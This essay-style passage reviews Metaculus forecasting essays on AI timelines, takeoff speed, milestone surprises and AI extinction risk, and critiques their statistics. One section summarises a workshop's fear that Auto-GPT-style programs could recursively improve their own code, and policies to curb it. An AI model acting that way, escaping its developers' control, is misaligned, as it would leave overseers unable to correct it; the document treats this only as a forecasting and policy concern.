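The essay's main target was Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when it would become affordable to train a transformative model, using biological yardsticks such as the size of the human brain and the computation performed by evolution. Erdil quoted the resulting dates from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and called them "extremely optimistic", meaning too early. Converting each date into doublings from 2022, at 20 years each, shows how far apart the two forecasts are:

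| Transformative AI by | Bio Anchors | Phase transition by then, in Erdil's exponential model | Bayes factor needed to get from Erdil's figure to Cotra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | more than 10% | 5% | more than 2 |
| 2055 | 50% | 11% | 8 |
| 2100 | 80% | 24% | 13 |

Erdil and Cotra disagree mildly about the next 14 years and strongly about the century. Erdil accepted that the present looks most like a world two to five doublings away from a transition, which is close to Cotra's dates. They disagreed about how far that impression should outweigh the historical record. Erdil thought it should count for little because it rests on the long extrapolation that a big enough model, trained for long enough, will perform at human level, and that this performance will then transform the world economy.

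Erdil's scepticism is reasonable, but a factor of 6 is easier to reach than the essay suggests. Three independent pieces of evidence, each only twice as likely if the transition is near, would give a factor of 8. Erdil didn't list the evidence from AI and estimate a factor for each item, so "nowhere close" is a judgement without numbers where the argument most needs them. Cotra moved the other way at about the same time. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Cotra's median for transformative AI went from 2050 in 2020 to 2040 in 2022.

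### What two data points can support

The historical record here contains only two finished phases, so the results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Erdil showed this by running a second model with a Pareto distribution, which makes extremely long phases far more likely. Solved the same way and with the same data, it gives about a 5% chance of a transition within two doublings and a median of about 175 more doublings, compared with 11 under the exponential model. After 175 doublings, GWP would be larger by a factor with 53 digits. Erdil preferred the exponential model because growth on that scale probably exceeds what physics allows, which seems right.

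Milder changes matter less:

- With a flat prior on λ in place of the Jeffreys prior, the chance of a transition within two doublings rises to 20% and the median falls to about 7. The Bayes factor needed drops from 6 to 4.
- Hanson also published a fit with an extra phase of 3.2 doublings between farming and modern industry. Counting it as a third finished phase again gives about 20% and 7. Hanson suspected that the extra phase was only a way of smoothing a slow transition, which supports Erdil's decision to leave it out.
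- Hanson mentions the growth of animal brains, about 16 doublings, as a still earlier phase. Adding it leaves Erdil's results almost unchanged, at 13% and 11.

So the claim that a transition within 40 years starts out well below even odds survives most reasonable choices. The exact 14% doesn't.

More fundamentally, the exponential model assumes that after 10 doublings, a phase is no more likely to end in the next one than a phase that has just begun. Hanson, by contrast, took the lengths of past phases as samples of the current one's length, and found that the industrial phase should already have ended, in 1976 or 1996. Hanson also suggested that a faster mode of growth becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, which would make phases similar in length. The two finished phases are close in length, and two draws from an exponential distribution would be this close only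 about 9% of the time. This is weak evidence for an earlier transition than Erdil's model implies. Erdil did try a gamma distribution, which can represent phases that cluster around a typical length, and reported somewhat later dates than with the exponential.

The forecast also depends on how time is measured. Measuring it in doublings of GWP implies that the chance of a transition depends on the growth of the whole economy. If AI is the likely cause, one could instead measure time by the growth of computing power or research effort in AI. That growth has been much faster, so the transition would come sooner in calendar years. We can't tell from Erdil's two past transitions which measure is right, because nothing comparable to AI research existed during either.

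### Two incompatible histories

Erdil's essays rely on conflicting accounts of past growth. *Hyperbolic takeoff* takes its B from a smooth curve on which growth has always been accelerating, while in *Phase transitions and AGI* growth stays steady for long periods and then jumps. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that either process could have produced the far faster growth since the Industrial Revolution. If Hanson's phases are the better description, a B of 0.5 is only the result of fitting a smooth curve to a series of jumps, and there is little reason to expect AI to follow that curve.

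The evidence is mixed. Hanson's phases fit the data with an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which went to infinity in 2004. But Hanson's fit has more free parameters, and it predicted that industrial growth would approach a doubling every 6.3 years, which hasn't happened. Roodman's curve, with random shocks added, tracks most of the record well, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions are only small deviations from it. But when Roodman fitted the model only to earlier data and projected forward, GWP in 1820, 1870 and 1913 came out above the 90th percentile of the projections, which suggests that the Industrial Revolution was a real break. Roodman's tests also show that growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the last half-century has been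 far below the long-run trend.

Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* offers an explanation for the slowdown. For most of history, more output led to more people, who produced more ideas and so still more output. This loop broke in rich countries when their birth rates fell, and growth stopped accelerating. AI that could do the work of people would restore the loop, because an economy can turn output into AI workers. On this account, a hyperbolic curve can fit the distant past, fail for the last century, and become relevant again after AGI. This is the best defence of Erdil's use of Roodman's B. It also means Roodman's date of 2047 shouldn't be read as a forecast of AGI, and Erdil didn't use it as one.

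Both histories rely on rough estimates. Hardly anyone counted people before modern times, let alone measured their output, and for most of the period researchers estimate GWP by multiplying a guess at the population by a subsistence income. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge reasonable debate about how reliable these figures are, and cite Benjamin Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* as part of it. Erdil noted in the contest essay that the hunting phase might have begun around 200,000 BCE rather than two million years ago.

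Other outside-view estimates for this century are somewhat higher than the 24% in Erdil's exponential model. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, tentatively gave a 30% chance that GWP would grow by more than 30% in a year by 2100, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI being developed. A year after the contest, Erdil and Besiroglu themselves estimated that widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century was about as likely as not.

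### Worlds without transformative AI by 2050

In Erdil's phase model, every future without a transition looks the same. steven0461 asked how such futures might come about, and sketched a dozen scenarios for the period to 2050. According to Metaculus' summary, the three most likely were:

- **Hard AI (21%):** a transformative model takes much more computation than the baseline forecast expects.
- **Stabilized World (16%):** regulators and other actors coordinate to prevent or delay major investment in advanced AI.
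- **Ruined World (14%):** a catastrophe strikes before anyone would have built transformative AI.

These percentages are conditional on there being no transformative AI by 2050, so the overall probability of each scenario is its percentage multiplied by the probability of that condition. If the chance of no transformative AI by 2050 is 40%, for instance, the chance of the Hard AI scenario is about 8%, and the chance of a Ruined World is just under 6%. Someone who thinks transformative AI is nearly certain by 2050 can accept all of steven0461's percentages and still consider every scenario unlikely.

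The list shows that a forecaster can give transformative AI a low probability without believing the technology is difficult. Of the 51 percentage points in the top three scenarios, 30 belong to worlds in which people stopped AI on purpose or a disaster got in the way. Two forecasters could both give a 60% chance of transformative AI by 2050 but recommend different things because they disagree about the other 40%. The one who expects Hard AI might see time to prepare, while the one who expects a Ruined World would worry about nuclear weapons or pandemics.

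The essay also spreads the probability widely, with the other nine or so scenarios sharing 49%, about 5% each on average. It will be difficult to score even in 2050. If transformative AI has arrived by then, the percentages won't apply, because they are conditional on it not arriving. If it hasn't, observers would still have to agree on the main reason, and a world with strict regulation and disappointing models would fit two of the scenarios.

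A later Metaculus question, *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence* (2024), covers part of this in a form that can be resolved. It also requires that no major global conflict occur, and 99 forecasters gave it a combined 5%. This implies that a peaceful world in which AI stays weak or tightly controlled is unlikely. The forecast is compatible with steven0461's percentages, which divide up the worlds without transformative AI and don't depend on how likely those worlds are. The question is also about AGI, which could exist in 2050 without having transformed anything.

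## What did essayists find when they examined the crowd's forecasts?

The other two winners, Marius Hobbhahn and AABoyles, worked from existing Metaculus forecasts. *AI safety and timelines*, an entry that didn't win, also used them. The three essays date from the same few weeks of 2022 and cite some of the same forecasts, but interpret them very differently.

### Fifteen years or seven months

In Metaculus' *Will transformative AI come with a bang?*, Hobbhahn tried to find out whether forecasters expected a fast or a slow takeoff, but saw a problem with each way of measuring this. Looking for a jump in economic growth after transformative AI could be circular, because some people define transformative AI by its effect on growth. A jump in automation or a Nobel-worthy discovery might come from narrow systems without any takeoff. The time from AGI to superintelligence depends heavily on how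 one defines the two. Hobbhahn consulted all of these measures and counted a takeoff as fast if it took less than two years, a cut-off Hobbhahn called somewhat arbitrary.

The community's medians at the time were:

| Question | Median |
|---|---|
| Low-bar AGI | 2042 |
| High-bar AGI | 2057 |
| Time from low-bar AGI to superintelligence | 7.15 months on one question, 13.5 on another |
| Growth of GWP, averaged over ten years, passes 6% | 2081 |
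| GWP exceeds that of every earlier year by 30% | 2098 |
| Growth of GWP, averaged over ten years, passes 10% | 2131 |
| An AI wins a Nobel prize | 2192 |
| Large-scale automation | 2224 |

Two questions were directly about takeoff. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, the user casens (2021) asked how long it would take to get the first superintelligent AI, and the answer was 7.15 months. Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) is about a superintelligent "oracle", an AI that answers questions instead of acting in the world. Both questions count from the creation of weak AGI, and according to Hobbhahn, both define superintelligence as being better than people at basically every task.

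Such a system should easily clear the high bar. One of the high-bar tests, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, is a two-hour conversation with text, images and audio, in which human judges try to catch the machine out. A superintelligent AI would pass that, though an oracle that handled only text might not. Call the dates of low-bar AGI, high-bar AGI and superintelligence *L*, *H* and *S*. If superintelligence always clears the high bar, *H* can't be later than *S*, and so

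*H* − *L* ≤ *S* − *L*.

Superintelligence therefore cannot arrive before high-bar AGI. The crowd expected superintelligence about a year after low-bar AGI, but its dates for low-bar and high-bar AGI were 15 years apart. Hobbhahn called this a "clear contradiction" and compared it to predicting that a person will reach Mars before anyone reaches the stratosphere.

That is a little too strong, because one can't safely subtract medians. Here are five invented futures that a forecaster might consider equally likely:

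| Low-bar AGI | High-bar AGI | Superintelligence | Wait from low-bar AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2031 | 2031 | 1 year |
| 2035 | 2036 | 2036 | 1 year |
| 2042 | 2057 | 2060 | 18 years |
| 2060 | 2061 | 2061 | 1 year |
| 2080 | 2081 | 2081 | 1 year |

This forecaster's median dates for the two bars are 2042 and 2057, and their median wait for superintelligence is one year. These answers are nearly the same as the Metaculus crowd's, and they don't contradict each other.

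But the forecaster has to hold a rather specific belief. In April 2022, shortly after Hobbhahn's figures, the crowd gave about a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow low-bar AGI within 27 months. If it also gave more than a 75% chance that low-bar AGI would arrive before autumn 2054, at least half of the probability for high-bar AGI would have to fall before 2057, which would contradict the median. If it gave low-bar AGI a little less than 75% by that date, the forecasts can be consistent, but only if nearly all the slow takeoffs begin with an early low-bar AGI. Someone could believe that, for example because a system that barely passes the tests early is likely to be good at little else, but it's doubtful that hundreds of forecasters had this in mind.

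Hobbhahn offered three possible explanations. Forecasters may have taken the inside view when asked how long AGI will take to become superintelligent, picturing a program that can be copied, sped up and set to improve itself, but the outside view when asked when a machine will pass a list of tests, thinking of past predictions that were too early. Different people may have answered the different questions. Or each person's answers may have been consistent, and the inconsistency arose when Metaculus combined them.

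The mismatch had shrunk but not disappeared by late October 2025. The medians for the two bars were then about 68 months apart, while casens's question stood at 32.6 months and the oracle question at 22.4. By Hobbhahn's cut-off, the crowd now expected a slow takeoff on casens's question and, just barely, a fast one on the oracle question. The middle half of the oracle forecast ran from five months to more than 13 years, so its median alone conveyed very little.

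### Why the economy seemed to lag

The economic forecasts in Hobbhahn's table suggested a slower takeoff. Hobbhahn reasoned that if people expected AI to transform the world within months, their dates for AGI and for an economic boom shouldn't be 50 years or more apart.

Barnett, in *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*, asked whether output would rise by at least 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI. The crowd put the probability at 70%. Hobbhahn thought anyone who believes in a fast takeoff should forecast close to 100%, but didn't count the crowd's forecast as strong evidence for or against one. Growth of 30% might come in the first year or the fifteenth, unaligned AI might produce no growth, or the economy might grow by 20% every year without ever reaching 30%.

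Barnett's question also helps to test whether the late economic dates conflict with the AGI dates. Suppose that only human-level AI could make the world economy grow by 30% in a year, and that it has a 70% chance of doing so within 15 years of arriving. For the chance of such a year by 2098 to be 50%, the chance that human-level AI has arrived must reach about 71% (50 divided by 70) at some point between 2083 and 2098. That is quite believable given a median of 2057 for high-bar AGI. The 2098 date could therefore follow from a 30% doubt that the boom happens at all, together with a long tail of late dates for AGI, so it doesn't imply a slow takeoff.

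Other pairs of forecasts are harder to defend. If the world economy grew by 3% a year for seven years and then by 30% a year for three, its average growth over the decade would be 10.5%. So anyone who expects 30% growth to last should expect the ten-year average to pass 10% about two years after the first such year. The crowd's median dates for these two events were 33 years apart. It's more likely that nobody had compared the two questions than that forecasters expected a single year of very fast growth followed by stagnation.

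By September 2024 the crowd had lowered its answer to Barnett's question to 57% and brought the date of the 30% jump forward from 2098 to 2051. On the same assumptions, these two forecasts imply about an 88% chance of human-level AI before 2051. In another Metaculus question, the user nostramus asked how long after AGI it would take for world output to exceed that of every earlier year by 25%. The median forecast at that time was only 3.4 years. This fits Hobbhahn's finding that people predict a much faster takeoff when asked about it directly than their separate date forecasts suggest.

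Hobbhahn gave the remaining indicators less weight. Nobel committees lag behind the science and follow old traditions, so the 2192 forecast may reflect how the prize is awarded more than how AI progresses. Hobbhahn took a 68% forecast about deep learning, the method behind most current AI, as mild evidence for a slow takeoff, because larger models and more data had improved such systems fairly steadily, but wasn't very confident in this argument. Some people also reject economic measures altogether. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* calls world GDP overrated for both purposes. If that is right, AGI could arrive early and be dangerous even if the economic boom comes late.

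Hobbhahn concluded that most of the forecasts were mild evidence against a fast takeoff. That evidence is even weaker if some of the late dates in the economic forecasts reflect only doubt about growth. The essay's other conclusion, that small changes in wording lead to vastly different forecasts, has held up better.

Three and a half years later, the economist Cunningham (2025) similarly observed in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* that Metaculus forecasters expected rapid progress in AI capabilities, but expected economic variables to stay relatively flat over the next hundred years. Cunningham noted that such smooth forecasts could still be consistent with dramatic expectations if forecasters were uncertain about the pace of AI or disagreed with one another.

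Suppose, for example, that everyone is certain AI will one day cut the share of adults in the labour force from 60% to 20% within a year, but thinks this is equally likely to happen in any of the next hundred years. The average forecast then falls by only 0.4 points a year and the median stays at 60% for fifty years, so neither looks like the collapse that everyone expects.

Uncertainty over AGI's date can hide its effects on the forecasts for only a limited time, though, because the crowd expected AGI within a decade or so. If the median for an economic variable hardly moves in a hundred years, the forecasters on that question must think AI is at least as likely as not to leave the variable roughly unchanged.

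*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, suggests that the gap between AGI forecasts and growth forecasts can't be explained entirely by different people making them. From October 2025 to February 2026, the researchers asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public about both AI progress and economic growth. The economists gave a combined 61% probability to two scenarios in which AI would be far more capable by 2030. In the milder one, AI completes coding tasks that would take a person five days and runs research laboratories with some supervision. Yet the median respondent in every group expected annual US growth of only 2.5%.

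The economists explained this by noting that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, that human labour remains a bottleneck in many sectors, and that power plants and data centres take years to build. Even when told to assume the faster scenario, in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, the median economist predicted growth of 3.5% a year to 2050. That would make the US economy about 25% larger in 2050 than in the economists' ordinary forecast. They were very unsure, giving an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in 2050.

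So a forecaster can expect both very capable AI and an ordinary economy without contradiction. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about one country and about AI that falls short of some definitions of AGI, so its figures can't be compared directly with Barnett's 57%. But they do suggest that forecasters mainly disagree about how quickly capable AI turns into output. A date alone for AGI or for a boom doesn't reveal a forecaster's view on this. Metaculus now asks about such links in its own labour forecasts, with added questions that assume no further AI progress or strong economic growth. Cunningham proposed something close to a fortified essay contest, in which a sponsor would fund a couple of dozen economics graduate students to write very explicit five-page forecasts, with prizes for the most compelling.

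### How AABoyles tested for surprise

*Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*, a Metaculus essay by AABoyles, started from a tweet by Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, about AI advances that had once seemed very difficult. Metaculus had run questions on most of them, and AABoyles looked back at the forecasts. AABoyles argued that if forecasters had generally been surprised by how soon the advances came, people should expect transformative AI sooner as well. The essay also covered several challenges that AI had yet to master.

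| Field | What had happened | Surprise? |
|---|---|---|
| Protein folding | Forecasters were nearly certain of a breakthrough by 2031 | No |
| Image generation | The expected date for a manga magazine to credit an AI kept getting closer | Kinda |
| StarCraft | AI beat a professional in January 2019, much sooner than forecast | Yes |
| Poker with three or more players | Forecasters were near the middle on a 2016 question, which expired two years before the breakthrough | No |
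| Winograd schemas (working out what a pronoun refers to) | The organisers cancelled the competitions | No |
| Montezuma's Revenge (an Atari game) | The predicted date had passed without success | Don't know yet, but probably not |
| Physical activity | Robots couldn't yet assemble Lego sets or win football matches | Don't know yet |
| Academic tests | The deadlines hadn't arrived | Don't know yet |
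| Programming | Forecasters expected it soon, and it came sooner | Yes |

AABoyles's rule of thumb was that a predicted date moving closer to the present meant surprise. The essay calls this rule "extremely simplistic", and it can mislead. For example, AABoyles noted that when AI won at StarCraft, the crowd's predicted date was still six months away. But forecasters on an open question can put probability only on future dates, so the event always arrives before their median date, however well they saw it coming. AABoyles also noted that, before the competition began, the crowd had expected to wait 18 months, which is better evidence of surprise.

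Another StarCraft question, on when AI would dominate the game, puzzled AABoyles because the answer always seemed to be seven months away. A sensible forecaster could produce this pattern. Someone who sees a steady 9.4% chance of success each month will have a median forecast of seven months today, and the same next month if AI hasn't succeeded by then. The pattern suggests a mistake only if it lasts a long time. At that rate, the chance of waiting more than three years is under 3%, so by then the forecaster should have lowered the monthly estimate.

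The choice of milestones is a bigger problem. Brundage's tweet was about recent AI successes, and a list of successes will contain more milestones that arrived early than late. Montezuma's Revenge got into the table because AABoyles then looked for challenges that were still open. The best program came close to meeting one of that question's criteria but needed 1.2 billion frames of play, 24 times the number allowed.

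AABoyles acknowledged that the tally was informal and that no threshold for surprise had been set in advance. AABoyles also warned readers not to count the answers and conclude that forecasters are surprised a third of the time (two clear cases out of the six with a verdict), and added that a well-calibrated forecaster should be surprised by slow progress about as often as by fast progress. The entries also don't all mean the same thing. When Metaculus announced the winners, it said that progress on Winograd schemas may have fallen short of expectations, but AABoyles had written that the crowd probably wouldn't have been surprised, since AI had improved greatly on a similar test.

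Prieto tested the same issue using scored forecasts in a review for Open Philanthropy. The review pooled the questions from the forecasting tournament behind the contest and found no evidence that Metaculus had overestimated or underestimated AI progress overall. Nobody had chosen those questions because something impressive had happened, but most of them measured incremental gains, so they could have missed the sort of breakthrough that interested AABoyles.

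AABoyles's final argument doesn't depend on the tally being representative. Narrow AI had caught forecasters off guard at least twice, so general AI could too, and people have to prepare for a sudden transformation before it happens. The argument is sound, but it supports preparing early rather than expecting AI early. AABoyles had hoped to learn about timelines, and the evidence shows little about those.

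### Multiplying three forecasts to get 4%

The author of Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines* wanted to know how much danger the crowd's forecasts implied. No question in the essay asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century, so the author combined three that each covered a part of it. On 10 April 2022, the crowd's answers were:

- 30% that the human population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period by 2100, which Metaculus calls a global catastrophe;
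- 20% that AI would be the cause, if there was a global catastrophe;
- about 67% that the population would fall by 95% or more, if there was an AI catastrophe.

The author multiplied these to get

0.3 × 0.2 × 0.67 = 0.0402,

or about a 4% chance of near or total extinction from AI.

The calculation is valid for a single forecaster, as it was for steven0461's conditional percentages. The events don't have to be independent, because the later questions assume that the earlier events happened. But the event a later question assumes must be the same one the earlier question asked about. Metaculus worded the question about the cause as if there would be only one catastrophe, though a nuclear war and an AI disaster could both happen in the same century.

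Multiplying the medians of a crowd is less reliable. Consider two invented crowds of three people each, all of whom agree on the 67%:

| Crowd | Chance of a catastrophe | Chance that AI is the cause | Resulting chance of extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 90% | 6% |
| | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| | 60% | 20% | 8% |
| Second | 10% | 20% | 1% |
| | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| | 60% | 90% | 36% |

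Both crowds have medians of 30% and 20%, so multiplying them gives an estimate of 6% for each crowd. The median person in the first crowd puts the chance of extinction from AI at 6%, but the median person in the second puts it at 2%. The second crowd's average is 13%, because one member is very worried. The result therefore depends on whether the same people give high answers to both questions, which we can't tell from the published medians. We also don't know whether the same people answered all three Metaculus questions.

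Multiplying medians is reasonably safe when the same people answer every question and broadly agree, or when those who give the highest forecasts on one question also give the highest on the others. In the second case, the product equals the median person's own estimate of the combined probability. Otherwise, it's better to ask for the combined probability directly, or to have each forecaster multiply their own numbers before the median is taken. Errors also compound, so if each of the three forecasts is a quarter too high, the product is nearly twice what it should be.

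The author compared the 4% with two earlier estimates. An analysis from November 2021 had multiplied a 3.7% chance of an AI catastrophe by 70% to get about 2.6%. The author's recalculation with the community's older figures, 20%, 25% and 67%, gave 3.35%. Using different inputs from roughly the same date changed the estimate slightly more than the next four and a half months of forecast updates did.

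That news had little to do with AI, either. The crowd's overall risk of catastrophe rose from 20% to 30%, but the share attributed to AI fell from a quarter to a fifth. The implied chance of an AI catastrophe therefore rose from 5% to 6%, and the chance of one from other causes from 15% to 24%. Russia's invasion of Ukraine may have been the reason. A reader who saw only the final estimate rise from 3.35% to 4.02% could easily conclude forecasters had become much more worried about AI.

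The essay also quotes a 41% forecast that a world with superintelligent AI would not turn out to be a positive one. If superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, which is probably close to what the crowd believed given its median of 2037 for low-bar AGI, this implies about a 33% chance of a disappointing or terrible future, compared with only a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. Both figures could be right, because people might lose control of their future without a tenth of them dying within five years, or the disaster might come after 2100. But the gap is large, and the essay does not examine it.

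### The same forecasts, read two ways

In late 2020 the crowd gave an 80% chance of a breakthrough in protein folding before 2031. The forecast jumped to 99% after DeepMind announced its results. AABoyles expressed no surprise at the progress, but *AI safety and timelines* says that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, probably came faster than most people expected.

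The two judgements are compatible, because one is about whether the breakthrough would come and the other is about when. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so the result of a coin toss carries one bit. At 80%, the breakthrough coming at all carried only about 0.3 bits. But an 80% chance over ten years is roughly 15% a year, if the yearly chance is constant, so the breakthrough coming in the first year carried about 2.7 bits. By this measure, AABoyles should perhaps have put "Kinda" for protein folding. The poker forecast was near 50%, so either outcome would have carried about one bit.

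The essays disagreed more seriously about the crowd's forecast of a short gap between AGI and superintelligence. Hobbhahn found it inconsistent with other forecasts and trusted it less. *AI safety and timelines* used it as a premise, along with the view that a sufficiently capable AI would threaten humanity by default. By April the median forecast for the gap had fallen to just under six months, with a 25% chance of less than seven weeks. The crowd also gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve the problem of controlling advanced AI before the first AGI. The essay's author concluded that waiting until AGI existed to do alignment research, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, would leave too little time.

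The author was more sceptical of other numbers. The crowd's forecast of AI safety papers for the ten years from 2021 was less than double its forecast for the first five, which seemed to mean that research would slow down. The author found this implausible and suggested that researchers might start using different keywords. Hobbhahn checked the takeoff questions in a similar way. The same kind of check on the six-month figure would have revealed the 15-year gap between the two AGI dates.

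The author gave one caution about the six-month gap. Forecasters might expect a fast takeoff because they expected AGI to arrive late, when more computing power would be available. If so, an earlier AGI should mean a longer gap, as it does in Erdil's growth model. But while the author was writing, the median date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2037 and the gap shortened from 7.15 months to 5.95. A run of impressive AI results had just come out, and forecasters seem to have responded by making both forecasts more dramatic.

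Hobbhahn's criticism casts doubt on the six-month median, but the warning doesn't depend on that median being right. Even a one-in-four chance of having only a few months would be a strong reason to start safety research early, and Hobbhahn's essay doesn't rule that out.

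## Which other Metaculus formats paired writing about AI with forecasts?

The contest was open to anyone and paid only the winners. Metaculus also hired writers for its own outlet, the Metaculus Journal, and paid them by the essay. Metaculus later relied less on new essays and more on forecasting questions about arguments others had already published.

### How the Journal recruited writers

The Journal was running by 25 April 2022, when Metaculus released an audio episode by the forecaster Robert de Neufville. Metaculus advertised for writers, offering $300 an essay and $25 for each forecasting question. An essay needed at least 1,000 words and two linked questions, and a writer could submit up to five a month. A writer therefore earned at least $350 for an accepted essay, slightly more than the contest paid per entry on average, and contest entrants risked winning nothing. Metaculus promised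 extra pay for especially good essays that could attract several thousand page views.

Applicants sent a CV and a short pitch. They could be researchers, data scientists or "rationality enthusiasts", provided they knew their subject. Metaculus wanted the essays to introduce important topics and offer original analysis.

Unlike the contest, the advertisement required writers to compose original forecasting questions and publicly predict on them. Each essay therefore came with the writer's own forecasts, which Metaculus could later score.

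The drawback was that Journal writers couldn't examine the crowd's forecasts on a new question, as Hobbhahn and AABoyles did with old ones. Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't bias the rest. Writers also chose the questions that would test their own arguments, although Metaculus moderators review and edit the questions that users propose.

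AI was a small part of the Journal. The sample essays in the advertisement were about theories of inflation, nanotechnology, the Islamic State in Nigeria and the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in mathematics. Erdil wrote the last one. Metaculus released ten audio readings between 6 June and 4 September 2022, each 9 to 21 minutes long. They covered subjects such as a malaria vaccine, solar power, weight-loss drugs and the war in Ukraine, and none was mainly about AI.

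### Explainable AI and trust

The audio edition later included an AI essay, "Explainable AI and Trust Issues". Explainable AI is the field that tries to give people understandable reasons for what an AI system does. According to Metaculus's introduction, the essay starts from the idea that people often don't trust AI because it comes without explanations.

The author takes a definition of trustworthiness from a paper by Jacovi and colleagues. A system is trustworthy "to a contract" if it can meet a specific expectation, called the contract. People might trust one algorithm to make good recommendations and another to classify things correctly. If the second makes a grossly inappropriate classification, they feel betrayed and stop trusting it. But people may also continue to trust a system that doesn't deserve it. The author then looks at how the law currently deals with explanations for people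 whose data is used by companies such as Google and Facebook, and forecasts some related outcomes.

These forecasts accompany the essay's argument more than they support it. The essay mainly distinguishes being trusted from deserving trust, and no future event could show that distinction to be wrong. Readers can learn from a forecast whether a legislature is likely to require explanations or a company is likely to provide them, but not whether the explanations will be accurate or will help people place their trust better.

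A Metaculus question on this subject asked, "Will Facebook implement a feature to explain news feed recommendations before 2026?" A Yes would have established that Facebook offered explanations, but they could still have been misleading. The question resolved as ambiguous because, according to Metaculus, Facebook had introduced such a feature before the question opened, which the question's author hadn't known.

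### A policy report that depends on its forecasts

*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023), a report in the Journal, described a two-day workshop that Metaculus ran with the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI, a non-profit organisation co-founded by Aguirre, had recently published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on leading AI development. The workshop aimed to find the policies that would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI, meaning the risk that AI pursuing the wrong goals would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future.

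The organisers first wrote four scenarios for 2030. In one, society had chosen to stop AI at roughly the level of "GPT-5". In another, an international body controlled a single superintelligent system. In the third, the human population was shrinking, and in the fourth, humanity was extinct. Experts then named developments that would push the world towards each scenario. The organisers ranked these developments, matched the top twenty or so with possible policies, and turned the result into forecasting questions.

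About 20 people took part, in teams that combined technical and policy experts with at least one Metaculus Pro Forecaster. Metaculus selects its Pros for their accuracy and clear comments, and requires them to have at least 75 resolved questions and a year's experience. On average, only five or six people answered each question that Aldred reported.

The most detailed argument concerned programs such as Auto-GPT, which repeatedly call a language model to pursue a task. The fear was that such a program would improve the code around the model, then use the improved code to make further improvements. Participants considered two policies. API restrictions would prevent models from calling themselves through the interface programs use to reach them. Export controls would make it illegal for anyone in the US to release an open-source model above a certain level of power.

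| Policy | Chance of adoption by 2027 | Chance of self-improvement without it | Chance of self-improvement with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| API restrictions | 7% | 90% | 67% |
| API restrictions and export controls together | 5% | 90% | 60% |

Aldred concluded that making these policies more likely could be a high-impact use of effort for anyone who considers self-improving programs a significant worry. This argument depends on the forecasts, because without the gap between 90% and 67%, Aldred would have little reason to favour API restrictions over the other policies in the report.

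Because the premises are numbers, a reader can work out how much they support. Suppose that campaigners raised the chance of API restrictions by ten percentage points, from 7% to 17%. The chance of self-improvement would then fall by

0.10 × (90 − 67) = 2.3 points,

from about 88.4% to 86.1%. Whether that counts as high impact depends on how much the campaign costs and how dangerous self-improvement would be.

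The two rows of the table also suggest something that Aldred doesn't mention. If there is a 7% chance of API restrictions and a 5% chance of both policies, then five sevenths of the futures with API restrictions also have export controls. In those futures the chance of self-improvement is 60%. For the average across all futures with API restrictions to be 67%, the chance in the remaining two sevenths must be

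(67 − 5/7 × 60) ÷ 2/7 ≈ 84.5%.

So API restrictions alone would reduce the chance of self-improvement by only five or six percentage points, and most of the benefit would come from adding export controls. That is a lot to infer from a handful of forecasters, who may not all have answered both questions. Aldred advised readers to treat the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience".

Another difficulty is that some of the 23-point gap may have causes other than the API restrictions. A government that restricts APIs would probably regulate AI in other ways too, and it might act because of some alarming incident. The participants' 67% applies to futures in which the restrictions exist, along with whatever else is true of those futures.

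Such a forecast is also hard to test. Metaculus has a question type for arguments of this kind, the conditional pair, in which forecasters give one probability for an outcome if an earlier event happens and another if it doesn't. Once the earlier event is settled, Metaculus annuls the forecast that assumed the opposite and scores only the other. With a 7% chance of API restrictions, there would be a 93% chance that the 67% forecast was never scored. At most one of the two forecasts is scored, so no outcome can directly confirm the difference between them.

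Participants also gave an 80% chance to a "moderate AI catastrophe" by 2030, but only 2% to one that killed more than a tenth of humanity. The 80% depends heavily on Aldred's definition of "moderate", which required only that a disaster prompt a public statement of concern from one senior official, such as a cabinet member, in any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Readers who see only the 80% could easily imagine something much worse.

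The definition also matters to the policy argument. Participants gave the US a 30% chance of restricting the computing power used to train AI by 2025 if a moderate catastrophe happened first, and 10% otherwise. They reasoned that a "warning shot" would win support for policies that had seemed too extreme. It's plausible that a disaster would have this effect, but less plausible that a minister's statement about a minor one would.

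The forecasts also pointed to a possible drawback of restricting computing power. Participants thought restrictions would raise the chance of more than ten developers being at the frontier in 2030 from 51% to 68%, since the leaders could no longer pull ahead by using more hardware. More developers could mean a more intense race. The group that discussed this still expected the slowdown in AI progress to matter more, but it didn't forecast how the two effects would compare.

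### Essays that teach forecasting

In 2023 the Journal also ran a series by professional forecasters on forecasting methods. Metaculus' *Introducing 'Shared Vision'* lists three essays. De Neufville wrote about forecasting extraordinary events, and Ryan Beck wrote about when to depart from a base rate. Jared Leibowitch explained how writing fiction can improve a forecast, using as his example the question of whether AIs will be granted legal rights.

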